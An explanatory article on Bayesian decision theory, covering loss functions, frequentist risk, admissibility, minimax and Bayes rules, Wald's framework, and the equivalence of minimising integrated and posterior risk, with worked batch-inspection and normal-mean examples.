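# Bayesian decision theory: loss functions, integrated risk and the frequentist optimality of Bayes estimators

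## The parts of a statistical decision problem

Bayesian decision theory is the part of statistics concerned with choosing an action when the facts that determine its consequences are uncertain. It adds a loss function and a prior distribution to an ordinary statistical model. The loss function specifies how bad each possible error is, and the prior specifies how probable each state of affairs was before any data arrived. The recommended action is the one with the smallest expected loss given the data. Examples include estimating a physical constant, testing a hypothesis and deciding whether to accept a delivery of goods.

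Frequentist statisticians instead judge a method by its average performance over hypothetical repeated datasets, with the truth held fixed. This standard requires no prior, yet methods built from priors tend to perform well by it, and much of the theory concerns why they do and when they fail to.

Mathematicians weighed errors by their seriousness long before the theory was formalized. In the textbook chapter *Decision functions*, Parmigiani and Inoue trace the idea to Bernoulli, Laplace and Gauss. They also quote the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1887 that a person measuring a quantity wants the value that "may most advantageously be assigned" more than the one "most probably right", given how often errors occur and how serious they are.

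### States, observations, actions and losses

The state θ is what the decision maker does not know. It may be one of two possibilities, a number, or an entire probability distribution. The observation x is the data, and a capital X stands for the observation as a random quantity, before its value is seen. A statistical model f(x | θ) gives the probability (or probability density) of each observation under each state, and the data are informative only because this probability changes with θ. The action a is what the decision maker does after seeing the data, and the loss function L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is when the true state is θ.

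Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, illustrates the parts of a decision problem with the choice of class size in schools. The data come from Project STAR, an experiment on class size. The action is the class size, the state is the distribution of student outcomes under each possible size, and the loss combines those outcomes with the cost. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, gives an older example, in which a large buyer receives goods in lots of N items, inspects n of them at random and counts the defectives. Here θ is the number of defectives in the whole lot, the observation is the number in the sample, and the action is to accept or reject the lot.

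In a smaller version of the inspection problem, a batch is either good or bad, and the producer can ship it or hold it back. A single test flags 90% of bad batches and 20% of good ones. The loss is 10 for shipping a bad batch, 1 for holding a good one, and 0 for either correct action.

### Decision rules and their risk

A decision rule δ is a function that assigns an action δ(x) to each possible observation x. The decision maker can write it down before the test result comes in. When the action is a guess at a parameter, statisticians call the rule an estimator. With k actions and m possible observations there are kᵐ decision rules, so the batch problem has four.

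To compare rules, frequentists use the risk function,

R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(X))],

which is the expected loss of rule δ over repeated data when the truth is θ. In the batch problem it consists of two numbers, one for good batches and one for bad. Take the rule "hold if flagged". A good batch triggers a false alarm 20% of the time, at a cost of 1, so the risk is 0.2. A bad batch escapes the test 10% of the time, at a cost of 10, so the risk is 1. The same calculation for every rule gives the following.

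| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Always hold | 1 | 0 |
| Hold if flagged | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ship if flagged | 0.8 | 9 |

"Ship if flagged" is perverse, but the definition of a rule admits any function of the data, sensible or otherwise.

A randomised rule may also choose its action at random, with stated probabilities. Suppose the producer tosses a fair coin and follows "always hold" on heads and "hold if flagged" on tails. The risks are then the averages of the two rows, 0.6 for a good batch and 0.5 for a bad one. Randomised rules matter mainly because they fill the gaps between the non-randomised ones, so the attainable risk pairs, plotted as points in the plane, form a convex figure with no holes or dents.

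The estimation of a normal mean shows what a risk function looks like when θ can be any real number. Let X have a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and let the loss be the squared error (a − θ)². Kasy considers estimators of the form α + βX and finds the risk

R(θ, δ) = β² + (α + (β − 1)θ)².

The first term is the variance of the estimator and the second is its squared bias, where bias is the difference between the estimator's average value and θ. Reporting X itself (α = 0, β = 1) has risk 1 for every θ. Reporting X/2 has risk 1/4 + θ²/4, which is below 1 when θ is within about 1.73 of zero and grows without limit as θ moves further away.

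### Why risk functions seldom pick a winner

One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A rule that no other rule dominates is admissible. In the batch problem, "hold if flagged" dominates "ship if flagged" because its risks, 0.2 and 1, are lower than the corresponding risks of 0.8 and 9. We can therefore discard "ship if flagged" without knowing how common bad batches are. Similarly, with n > 1 independent observations from the normal distribution above, the average of all n has risk 1/n at every θ, so it dominates an estimator that uses only the first observation, which has risk 1.

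Dominance usually leaves several rules that it cannot rank. The three remaining batch rules are all admissible. "Always ship" has the lowest risk if the batch is good, "always hold" has the lowest if it is bad, and "hold if flagged" lies between them in both columns. The problem remains with more observations and more rules. The lecture chapter *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* has an example in which someone draws a ball from one of two urns and must name the urn from the ball's colour. Three colours and two answers make eight non-randomised rules. Dominance removes four of them. The other four have risks of (10, 0), (3, 1.2), (1, 3.6) and (0, 6) for the two urns, so any rule with a lower risk for one urn has a higher risk for the other.

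In general, no estimator has the lowest risk at every θ. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers θ0 shows why. In Kasy's formula this is the case β = 0, α = θ0, and the risk is (θ0 − θ)², which is large when θ is far from θ0 but zero when θ equals θ0. A uniformly best estimator would have to match this zero risk at θ0. Since θ0 could be any value, it would need zero risk everywhere, which is impossible when the data leave any doubt about θ. The constant estimator is also admissible, because only a rule that always answers θ0 can have zero risk there. Admissibility is therefore a weak recommendation. It rules out the clear defect of being dominated, but an admissible estimator may still be useless.

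Ranking whole risk functions requires a further principle. One option is the minimax criterion, which selects a rule with the smallest worst-case risk. A rule's worst-case risk is the largest value of R(θ, δ) over all θ. Among the four batch rules, "always hold" and "hold if flagged" tie with a worst-case risk of 1, even though "always hold" does not use a fairly informative test. The coin toss between them has a worst-case risk of 0.6, so neither is minimax once randomised rules are available. The criterion appeals to frequentists because it needs no prior, but low risk in any state other than the worst does not improve a rule's ranking.

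### Averaging over a prior

The Bayesian approach averages the risk function instead. A prior π(θ) is a probability distribution over the states before the data, and the integrated risk of a rule is

r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ,

with a sum in place of the integral when the states are finite in number. A Bayes rule, or Bayes estimator, minimises this quantity for a given prior and loss, and the smallest attainable value is the Bayes risk. If a fraction p of batches are bad, "hold if flagged" has integrated risk 0.2(1 − p) + p. Each of the other rules also reduces to a single number, so any two rules become comparable, and which one comes out ahead depends on p. Kasy compares the step to welfare economics. Dominance resembles Pareto improvement, where nobody loses and somebody gains, with the states in the role of the people. A prior then corresponds to a set of weights on different people's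 welfare.

Once the observation x is in hand, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the data:

π(θ | x) = f(x | θ) π(θ) / ∫ f(x | t) π(t) dt.

If 10% of batches are bad, the probability that a flagged batch is bad is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. The expected loss of an action under the posterior is its posterior risk, and choosing the action with the lowest posterior risk for each x leads back to a Bayes rule. (Many writers call the theorem itself "Bayes' rule". In decision theory a Bayes rule is a decision rule.)

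All this presupposes a prior, and Neyman, one of the founders of frequentist testing, thought that most applied problems do not come with one. His exception was a breeding experiment in which a hybrid plant, with one dominant and one recessive gene, fertilises itself and produces an offspring that looks dominant. Mendel's laws fix both the prior and the distribution of the data, so the calculation does not rest on opinion. The offspring has two dominant genes with probability 1/3 and is itself a hybrid with probability 2/3. If it is a hybrid, each of its own self-fertilised progeny shows the recessive trait with probability 1/4; if it is pure dominant, none do. If none of ten progeny shows the trait, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 90% that the offspring is pure dominant.

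Neyman regarded such cases as rare. He was willing to treat the state of a patient arriving at a clinic as random, but the problem as posed does not give its distribution. For batches of goods, he held that treating θ as random at all does "some violence against common sense". That seems too strong when a buyer has years of records from one steady supplier, because the past frequency of bad batches is then an ordinary statistic. His objection is more convincing for a first delivery from a new factory, where a prior can only express a judgement.

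### Wald's framework, 1939 to 1950

Abraham Wald gave the theory its general form. Ronald Fisher, Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed estimation and hypothesis testing along separate lines. Wald's 1939 paper placed both inside one mathematical structure for making decisions (Freeman 2008, *Abraham Wald*). MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* credits that paper with defining loss and risk functions, prior distributions, and Bayes, admissible and minimax rules. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, agrees that the paper contained the main concepts, "though not always under these names".

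Wald's lectures from February 1941 support the qualification. In the published version, *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (Wald, 1942), he used a "weight function" for errors and explained that in industrial production its values can often be losses in money. He called one rule "uniformly better" than another where later writers say that it dominates the other, but "admissible" and "risk function" already had their present meanings. He took it as a first principle that a statistician should choose an admissible rule, and noted that there are generally many.

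Wald then considered averaging the risk over prior degrees of belief and called the idea "very reasonable", provided that someone could express those beliefs as a probability distribution. He doubted that anyone could do so meaningfully, so he defined the "best" rule as the one with the smallest worst-case risk, now called the minimax rule. The lectures make no mathematical use of Bayes rules, though Wald remarked near the end that rules minimising an average of the risk "may be of special interest".

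By the end of the decade they had become part of his method. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax rules exist under much weaker conditions than he had previously assumed. His earlier conditions had excluded even the normal distribution with unit variance and an unrestricted mean. He began the paper with theorems on two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Schneeweiss's account of the correspondence with statistical decisions, the statistician chooses a decision rule, an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses θ, and a prior is a randomised strategy for Nature. Such a prior need not describe anyone's beliefs or any real frequency.

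Bayes rules serve as a tool most clearly in a proof about sequential testing, where the statistician examines items one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In 1948, Wald and his former student Jacob Wolfowitz showed that Wald's sequential probability ratio test is optimal, in that for given error rates it needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. This result is frequentist and involves no prior, but Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, report that their proof relied on a property of Bayes solutions. Wald's 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, brought the theory together, including complete class theorems, which give conditions under which a statistician loses nothing by considering only Bayes rules. Bayes rules were thus central to the theory even for problems in which, as Schneeweiss notes,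 θ is not random or its prior distribution is unknown.

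## How a loss function states the cost of an error

The batch problem used losses of 10 and 1 without explaining where they came from. One source for such numbers is a utility function U(θ, a), which measures how good the consequences of action a are when the state is θ. Suppose the producer earns 1 by shipping a good batch, loses 10 by shipping a bad one, and earns nothing by holding either kind. If the batch is good, the best available action earns 1, so holding it forgoes 1. If the batch is bad, the best action earns 0, so shipping it leaves the producer 10 worse off than necessary. In general,

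L(θ, a) = max_b U(θ, b) − U(θ, a),

where b ranges over the available actions. This loss is called regret. It is never negative, and it is zero for the best action in each state.

The course chapter *Bayesian statistics* instead defines loss as minus utility. The producer's losses are then −1 for shipping a good batch, 10 for shipping a bad one and 0 for holding. The two definitions differ by max_b U(θ, b), which depends on the state but not on the action. Adding such a term c(θ) to the loss adds c(θ) to the risk of every rule at θ, so it does not change which rules dominate others. It also adds ∫ c(θ) π(θ) dθ to the integrated risk of every rule, so the Bayes rules stay the same if this integral is finite.

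Switching between regret and minus utility can change which rule is minimax, because finding a worst case means comparing risks at different states. Under regret, "always hold" is not minimax, because the coin toss between it and "hold if flagged" has a lower worst-case risk. Under minus utility, "always hold" has risk 0 in both states. No rule can have a lower worst case, since the loss on a bad batch is either 0 or 10, so "always hold" is minimax and the producer never ships anything. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, argued that the minimax criterion should use regret, and this example supports his argument. But regret is awkward in another way, because a new action can raise the best attainable utility in one state and so change which of the old rules is minimax, even if the producer would never take that action.

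Subtracting a function of the state also helps when both the mean μ and the variance σ² of a normal sample are unknown. Under squared error, the sample average has risk σ²/n. Since σ² may be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk, and the minimax criterion cannot rank them. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, subtracts σ²/n from the risk, which leaves the average with 0 everywhere and makes it minimax. This result depends on μ being unrestricted. If μ must lie close enough to zero, the constant estimator 0 has a smaller worst case.

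### What the shape of a loss implies

For an estimate a of a number θ, the loss often depends only on the error a − θ. A symmetric loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Rougier (2017), in the lecture notes *Theory of Inference*, gives a case where this is wrong. Netflix predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, a client will give a film, and Rougier supposes that it recommends only films with a predicted 5. If the client would give a film 3 stars, predicting 5 produces a bad recommendation, while predicting 1 only keeps the film off the list. Netflix's public contest for prediction methods used squared error, which is 4 in both cases. Rougier proposes a loss of a − θ when the prediction is 5 and only a small penalty for lower predictions.

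Vets in the field need to know a donkey's weight to prescribe the right dose of a drug, so Milner and Rougier (2014), in *Of Donkeys and Nomograms*, built a chart that estimates the weights of Kenyan donkeys from tape measurements. An overestimate leads to too much of the drug and an underestimate to too little, and there is no reason to expect these errors to be equally harmful.

The rate at which the loss grows determines how heavily large errors count relative to small ones. One error of 10 produces the same loss as a hundred errors of 1 under squared error, but only as much as ten under absolute error. If θ is 1,000 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, the estimate that minimizes expected loss is 10 under squared error and 0 under absolute error, so the 1% possibility affects only the first estimate.

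A bounded loss never exceeds a fixed maximum, however large the error. For example, a traveller who reaches the gate a minute after it closes misses the flight, as does one who arrives an hour late. A bounded loss also guarantees that expected loss is finite. Under squared error, every estimate may have infinite expected loss if the distribution has very heavy tails.

When there are several parameters, the loss is usually the sum of their squared errors, so a smaller error in one parameter can make up for a larger error in another. This is reasonable for a company that pays the total cost of misjudging demand in all its shops. It is harder to defend when the parameters are different patients' responses to a drug, because a gain for one patient does not undo harm to another. Using a separate loss for each parameter would give each its own risk function and prevent this trade-off. Stein's result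 on estimating several means depends on the summed loss.

A more general quadratic loss gives the parameters unequal weights and can include products of their errors. Rougier shows that the Bayes estimator is the same for all such losses, provided that every nonzero error has a positive loss. He calls this either the "most attractive" or the "most disturbing" feature of the estimator. However, changing the weights can change which of two estimators has the lower frequentist risk.

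### Squared error as a local approximation

The statistician R. R. Bahadur gave a general argument for squared error, which Vos (2026), in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, sets out. Suppose that L(θ, a) is never negative, equals zero when a = θ, and is smooth in a. Its Taylor expansion around a = θ has no constant term, because a correct estimate costs nothing. It has no linear term either, because the loss has its minimum there and its slope must be zero. The first term that can remain is quadratic:

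L(θ, a) = ½ k(θ)(a − θ)² + smaller terms,

where k(θ) is the second derivative of the loss with respect to a, evaluated at a = θ. If k(θ) is positive, then for small errors the loss is approximately a multiple of squared error. For a loss that is symmetric in the error and smooth enough, the cubic term vanishes as well, so the approximation improves.

The loss 1 − exp(−e²/2), where e is the error, is approximately quadratic, e²/2, when e is small. At e = 0.1, the loss is 0.00499 and the approximation is 0.005. At e = 3, they are 0.99 and 4.5, because the loss levels off at 1 while the approximation keeps growing. The approximation is therefore most useful when there are enough data to make large errors rare.

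The quadratic approximation fails for absolute error, which has a kink at zero and so no second derivative there. It also fails for a loss such as e⁴, where k(θ) = 0 and the quadratic term disappears. If an asymmetric loss is smooth, the approximation hides the asymmetry. For example, the loss exp(e) − e − 1 is close to e²/2 for small errors in either direction, but it is about 4.4 at e = 2 and about 1.1 at e = −2, while the approximation gives 2 for both.

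Replacing squared error with another loss would not produce an estimator that is best at every θ. Vos extends the argument based on constant estimators to any loss that is zero only when the estimate is correct, as long as the quantity of interest varies with θ and the possible observations are the same for every θ.

### Convex losses and randomised rules

A loss is convex in the action if the loss at an average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared and absolute error are both convex. Under such a loss an estimator has nothing to gain from a chance draw. Suppose that a randomised rule, after observing x, chooses an action A at random, and let ā(x) be the average of A. Jensen's inequality gives

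L(θ, ā(x)) ≤ E[L(θ, A) | x]

for every θ. Averaging over x shows that the non-randomised rule ā has risk no higher than that of the randomised rule at any θ. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, any real randomisation makes the risk higher. In the normal mean problem, for example, a fair coin toss between X − 1 and X + 1 has risk 2, while their average, X, has risk 1.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove the result for rules that choose among finitely many non-randomised rules with fixed probabilities. They note that general randomised rules need extra conditions, because Jensen's inequality can fail in some infinite-dimensional spaces. The averaged rule may also not be measurable, in which case its risk is undefined.

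The argument also needs the average action to exist. The coin toss could improve the producer's worst case because no action lies halfway between shipping a batch and holding it. The argument also doesn't cover non-constant bounded losses on the whole real line, because they can't be convex. If the loss is 1 for any error above 1 and 0 for smaller errors, a random choice between −2 and 2 has an expected loss of ½ when θ = 2, while their average, 0, has a loss of 1.

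### Exchanging loss and prior

Multiplying the loss by a positive weight w(θ) makes errors more expensive in some states than in others. The integrated risk becomes

∫ w(θ) R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ = C ∫ R(θ, δ) π_w(θ) dθ,

where C = ∫ w(θ) π(θ) dθ and π_w(θ) = w(θ) π(θ)/C. If C is finite, π_w is a prior. Since C does not depend on the rule, the loss w(θ)L with prior π has the same Bayes rules as the loss L with prior π_w. Only the product of weight and prior matters.

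In the batch problem, suppose either error has a loss of 1, which is multiplied by a weight w of 10 for bad batches and 1 for good ones. If 10% of batches are bad, multiplying each proportion by its weight gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 for bad batches and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for good ones. The producer therefore makes the same decisions as someone who considers the two errors equally serious but believes that 1/1.9, or about 53%, of batches are bad.

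For weighted squared error, w(θ)(a − θ)², the text *Bayesian reports* gives the Bayes estimator as E[w(θ)θ | x] / E[w(θ) | x]. This is the posterior mean under the prior π_w, which is proportional to the original prior times w(θ). *Solutions to Problem Sheet 3*, from a course on Bayesian statistics, applies the weight exp(3θ²/4) to the estimation of a normal mean. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance ½, its density is proportional to exp(−θ²), and multiplying by the weight gives exp(−θ²/4), the shape of a normal density with variance 2. Under ordinary squared error, the estimate is X/3 when the prior variance is ½ and 2X/3 when it is 2. The weighted loss with prior variance ½ also gives 2X/3.

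If the prior variance is 1 instead, the product is exp(θ²/4), which has infinite total mass. Minimising the posterior risk still gives an estimate, 2X, which is further from the prior mean than the observation is. But the integrated risk is infinite for every estimator, so it can no longer be used to choose between them.

This exchange limits what an observer can learn about beliefs from decisions. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) discusses the difficulty for Savage's axioms, a set of conditions on preferences under which a person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Suppose someone will receive one prize if an event occurs and another if it does not, and is indifferent to swapping the two, whatever the prizes are. The standard reading, which assumes that a prize is equally valuable in every state, is that this person gives the event probability ½. But if the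 prizes are worth twice as much to the person when the event occurs, perhaps because their currency would then buy more, a probability of ⅓ would produce the same indifference, because ⅓ × 2 equals ⅔ × 1. As *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, the axioms do not imply that a prize is equally valuable in every state, and without that assumption infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

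One proposed solution is to ask people for their probabilities and accept the answers as evidence. Another is to study choices in which people can influence the event, as when a driver's care affects the chance of an accident. Many theorists have thought that choices alone can reveal beliefs only in such cases. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, this influence is sufficient to reveal beliefs, but that the same assumptions show it to be unnecessary. The problem matters to an auditor who wants to know what a producer believes, unless a contract or other evidence fixes the losses. It doesn't affect the producer's decision about what to ship, which depends only on the product of probability and loss.

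### When the loss is unknown

Scientists often cannot say how much loss an error would cause. A regulator, an engineer and another researcher may all use the same published estimate, and an error in it could have different consequences for each. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) rejected the treatment of significance tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure" that leads to decisions in Wald's sense. Neyman (1956) replied to several of Fisher's criticisms, partly by pointing to the long history of cost functions, but that history does not make the losses easier to determine. *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher's Approach to Testing* later weakened part of Fisher's complaint by using decision theory to describe tests that screen for notable results without choosing between a null and an alternative hypothesis.

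The teaching notes *Loss functions* (2017) state that a loss function "always exists but is sometimes not acknowledged". This claim has some merit, because anyone who prefers one estimate to another must regard some errors as worse than others. But knowing that a loss exists does not help the scientist write it down, and by the exchange argument, many combinations of loss and prior lead to the same estimate.

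The scientist can instead report the whole posterior and let readers apply their own losses. Bernardo, in *Integrated objective Bayesian estimation and hypothesis testing*, suggests also plotting the posterior expected loss of each possible value, which shows how much worse the alternatives are than the best estimate. This works well for one or two parameters. But someone who has to act still needs a loss, and a posterior over hundreds of parameters must be summarized before anyone can read it.

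A rough idea of the loss is often enough. In the batch problem with 10% bad batches, a flagged batch is bad with probability 1/3, so holding it is better if shipping a bad batch costs more than twice as much as holding a good one. An unflagged batch is bad with probability 1/73, so shipping it is better if shipping a bad batch costs less than 72 times as much as holding a good one. "Hold if flagged" is therefore the Bayes rule for every cost ratio between 2 and 72, and the producer does not need to know the exact ratio, which is 10.

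Rougier gives a similar example for reporting a set of plausible values. The loss is the size of the set plus a penalty κ if the set misses θ. He calls κ "a very inaccessible quantity", but whatever its value, the best set consists of the values with the highest posterior density. A value belongs in the set when its posterior density exceeds 1/κ, so κ affects only the set's size.

Information-based losses avoid practical costs and measure how far the distribution of data under the estimate is from the distribution under the truth. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

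L(θ, a) = ∫ f(x | θ) log[f(x | θ)/f(x | a)] dx.

For a normal mean with variance 1, the Kullback–Leibler loss equals (a − θ)²/2, which is half the squared error. Unlike squared error, it gives matching answers whether we estimate a variance or a standard deviation, because both describe the same distribution. This makes it a sensible default for describing data, but it doesn't measure the harm an error causes, such as the harm from a wrong dose.

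Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007), in *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, describe choosing a loss function as translating an informal aim into formal terms. They see no need to keep to squared error, particularly when a computer can evaluate methods under other losses. On this view, the scientist chooses a loss rather than discovering one that already exists, and has to explain why it suits the purpose of the study.

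## Integrated risk and posterior risk: two minimisations with one answer

A decision maker can choose the rule with the lowest integrated risk before any data arrive, or wait for the observation x and choose the action with the lowest posterior risk. Under mild conditions, both methods lead to the same decisions, even though the first averages over data that may never occur and the second uses only the observed data.

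### The batch problem both ways

Suppose that 20% of batches are bad. "Hold if flagged" has risk 0.2 for a good batch and 1 for a bad one, so its integrated risk is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The integrated risk is 2.0 for "always ship", 0.8 for "always hold" and 2.44 for "ship if flagged", so "hold if flagged" has the lowest of the four and is the Bayes rule.

The second method starts from the test result. Flagged bad batches make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all batches, and flagged good batches make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A flagged batch is therefore bad with probability 0.18/0.34, or 0.529. The posterior risk is 10 × 0.529 for shipping it and 1 × 0.471 for holding it.

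| Test result | Share of all batches | Probability that the batch is bad | Posterior risk of shipping | Posterior risk of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.34 | 0.529 | 5.29 | 0.47 |
| No flag | 0.66 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The producer should hold a flagged batch and ship an unflagged one, which is the same rule as before. Weighting the lower posterior risk for each type of batch by that type's share of all batches gives 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, the same integrated risk as before.

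Weighted by their shares, flagged batches contribute 1.8 to the integrated risk if the producer ships them and 0.16 if the producer holds them. Unflagged batches contribute 0.2 if shipped and 0.64 if held. The two minimisations agree because the integrated risk of any rule is the sum of one number from each pair, so choosing the smaller number in each pair gives the smallest total.

Minimising posterior risk also takes less work than comparing the integrated risks of all the decision rules. A test with 20 possible results and two actions has more than a million decision rules but only 40 posterior risks. MIT's *Bayes Procedures*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula for posterior risk with any finite number of states and actions. Each action's posterior risk is a fraction whose denominator, the overall probability of x, is the same for every action, so the decision maker can compare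 the numerators alone.

### The general argument

Let m(x) = ∫ f(x | t) π(t) dt be the prior predictive density, which describes how probable each observation is before anyone knows θ. Integrated risk is a double integral,

r(π, δ) = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) f(x | θ) dx ] π(θ) dθ,

in which the inner integral is the risk function. By Bayes' theorem, f(x | θ)π(θ) equals π(θ | x)m(x). Making this substitution and integrating over θ first gives

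r(π, δ) = ∫ [ ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) π(θ | x) dθ ] m(x) dx = ∫ ρ(δ(x) | x) m(x) dx,

where ρ(a | x) is the posterior risk of action a. Integrated risk is thus the average posterior risk over the data that the prior predicts.

Tonelli's theorem allows changing the order of integration whenever the loss is non-negative, even if the integral is infinite. Regret is always non-negative, and any other loss with a lower bound can be made non-negative by adding a constant. If the loss has no lower bound, its positive and negative parts may both have infinite averages, and then the integrated risk is undefined.

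We can choose a rule's action separately at each x. Suppose that δ* minimises posterior risk at every x. Then ρ(δ*(x) | x) ≤ ρ(δ(x) | x) for any other rule δ, and averaging both sides over m gives r(π, δ*) ≤ r(π, δ), so δ* is a Bayes rule. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, gives this proof and allows exceptions on a set of observations with probability zero under m. The same theorem is in *Bayes estimator* in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked proofs. This version requires the minimising actions to form a measurable function of x, because otherwise the rule's risk is undefined.

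Suppose the loss is squared error and the normal mean θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging Kasy's risk formula for the estimators α + βX over this prior gives an integrated risk of β² + α² + (β − 1)². This is smallest at α = 0 and β = ½, where it equals ½. So X/2 is the best estimator of this form, but a more complicated estimator might still be better. Minimising the posterior risk shows that there is none. The posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance ½, so an estimate a has posterior risk ½ + (a − x/2)². This is smallest at a = x/2 for every x, so no estimator of any kind has an integrated risk below ½.

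In *Elements of Decision Theory*, Randrianarisoa (2026) does both calculations for n observations. The Bayes estimator is the sample average multiplied by n/(n + 1). Its risk, averaged over the prior, is 1/(n + 1), compared with 1/n for the sample average. The posterior variance is also 1/(n + 1) for every dataset, so the second calculation needs no averaging over data.

The theorem also explains why a Bayesian never needs a randomised rule. The posterior risk of choosing an action at random is an average of the posterior risks of the possible actions, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The coin toss between "always hold" and "hold if flagged" improved the producer's worst case, but with 20% bad batches its integrated risk is 0.58, halfway between their respective risks of 0.8 and 0.36.

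### The converse

If the Bayes risk is finite, every Bayes rule minimises posterior risk for almost every x. Suppose δ is a Bayes rule, but for each x in some set A there is an action with a lower posterior risk than δ(x). Switching to the better actions on A, and keeping δ elsewhere, lowers the integrated risk by the integral of the improvement over A with respect to m, which is positive if A has positive probability under m. But δ already has the lowest possible integrated risk, so A must have probability zero.

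The argument requires a finite Bayes risk, because an infinite risk may remain infinite after an improvement on A. The better actions must also form a proper decision rule. Hoff handles this with a 1973 theorem by Brown and Purves, which gives a rule whose posterior risk at each x is within any chosen ε of the lowest attainable value.

"Almost every" refers to the prior predictive distribution, and the exceptions can matter. In an example from Hoff, the data are the number of successes in n trials, and the prior puts probability ½ on a success rate of 0 and ½ on a rate of 1. A Bayes estimator must equal 0 after no successes and 1 after n successes. It can take any value after a mix of successes and failures, because mixed results have probability zero under this prior. But if the true rate is ½ and n is large, a mixed result is nearly certain, so two Bayes estimators can have very different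 risks, and one can even dominate the other.

### Where the construction breaks

In some problems no Bayes rule exists. In lecture notes on decision theory, Hult gives an example with the same normal observation and prior. The loss is 1 if the estimate is below θ and 0 otherwise, so guessing too high incurs no loss. The posterior risk of an estimate a is the posterior probability that θ exceeds a. This is 0.5 at a = x/2, about 0.079 at x/2 + 1, and about 0.002 at x/2 + 2. Raising the estimate always lowers this risk, which approaches zero without reaching it.

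This problem comes from the loss function. In practice, overestimating usually causes some loss, and adding even a small penalty proportional to the size of the estimate ensures that a best estimate exists. Even with Hult's loss, a decision maker can bring the integrated risk as close to zero as desired. For example, X/2 + 2.19 has an integrated risk just below 0.001. When the set of actions is finite, as in the batch problem, a best action always exists because one of finitely many posterior risks must be the smallest.

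In other problems every rule has infinite integrated risk. Suppose that n observations come from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance v are both unknown. Let v have the prior density exp(−1/v)/v², which has an infinite mean, and given v, let μ be normal with mean 0 and variance v. If v were known, the lowest integrated risk under squared error would be v/(n + 1). An estimator that doesn't use v can't do better, and the average of v/(n + 1) over the prior is already infinite. Every estimator therefore "minimises" integrated risk, even one that ignores the data. Posterior risk still distinguishes between estimators because it is finite after a single observation, and the sample average multiplied by n/(n + 1) minimises it for every dataset.

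Authors handle this case differently. Hoff notes that, for this reason, some authors define a Bayes estimator as a minimiser of posterior risk. Hult reserves the term "formal Bayes rule" for a rule that minimises a finite posterior risk at every x. The course notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) keep the definition based on integrated risk and state the theorem only for problems in which some rule has finite risk.

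The two minimisations can also disagree when a constraint applies to the rule as a whole. Suppose the producer has room to hold only 20% of all batches. "Hold if flagged" would hold 34%, which exceeds the limit. The producer's best rule is then to hold each flagged batch with probability 10/17, or about 59%, and ship all the rest, for an integrated risk of about 1.04. This rule ships some flagged batches even though holding has the lower posterior risk for each of them. Randomising now helps because the storage limit links decisions that were previously separate.

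### Belief or weighting

The theorem connects two ways of understanding a prior, which Hoff labels "subjective" and "pragmatic". For the subjective Bayesian, the prior describes beliefs about θ, and the posterior describes those beliefs after seeing the data. The natural choice is then the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior, and data that did not occur are irrelevant. The pragmatic Bayesian uses the prior to weight values of θ by how much low risk matters there, and chooses a rule before seeing the data. Since both reach the same procedure, the pragmatic Bayesian can use the posterior to compute it without holding the beliefs that the posterior describes.

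Estimating the normal mean θ by a fraction of X shows how the weights work. X/2 and 0.9X are the Bayes estimators for normal priors centred at zero with variances 1 and 9. X/2 has lower risk than X only when θ is within about 1.73 of zero. By Hoff's formula, 0.9X has lower risk than X when θ is within about 4.36 of zero, but its risk at zero is 0.81, compared with 0.25 for X/2. Someone who chooses the larger variance gives up some accuracy near zero to improve on X over a wider range, and may do so without any opinion about where θ is.

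Kasy presents a theorem from the theory of choice that gives one reason to combine risks by a weighted average. Suppose that a person can rank any two risk functions, never prefers one that is higher at every θ, and keeps the same ranking of two risk functions when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Then ranking by integrated risk under some prior gives the same order as the person's ranking.

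The argument depends mostly on the last condition, independence, which the minimax criterion violates. The criterion ranks "always hold" and "hold if flagged" equally, so under independence they should remain tied when each is mixed half and half with "hold if flagged". But mixing "always hold" with "hold if flagged" gives the coin toss, which has a lower worst case than "hold if flagged", and mixing "hold if flagged" with itself changes nothing. A minimax statistician can answer that the whole purpose of the mixture is to hedge against the worst state, so the condition assumes what is in dispute. Kasy, too, finds independence more debatable than the requirement that a rule be admissible.

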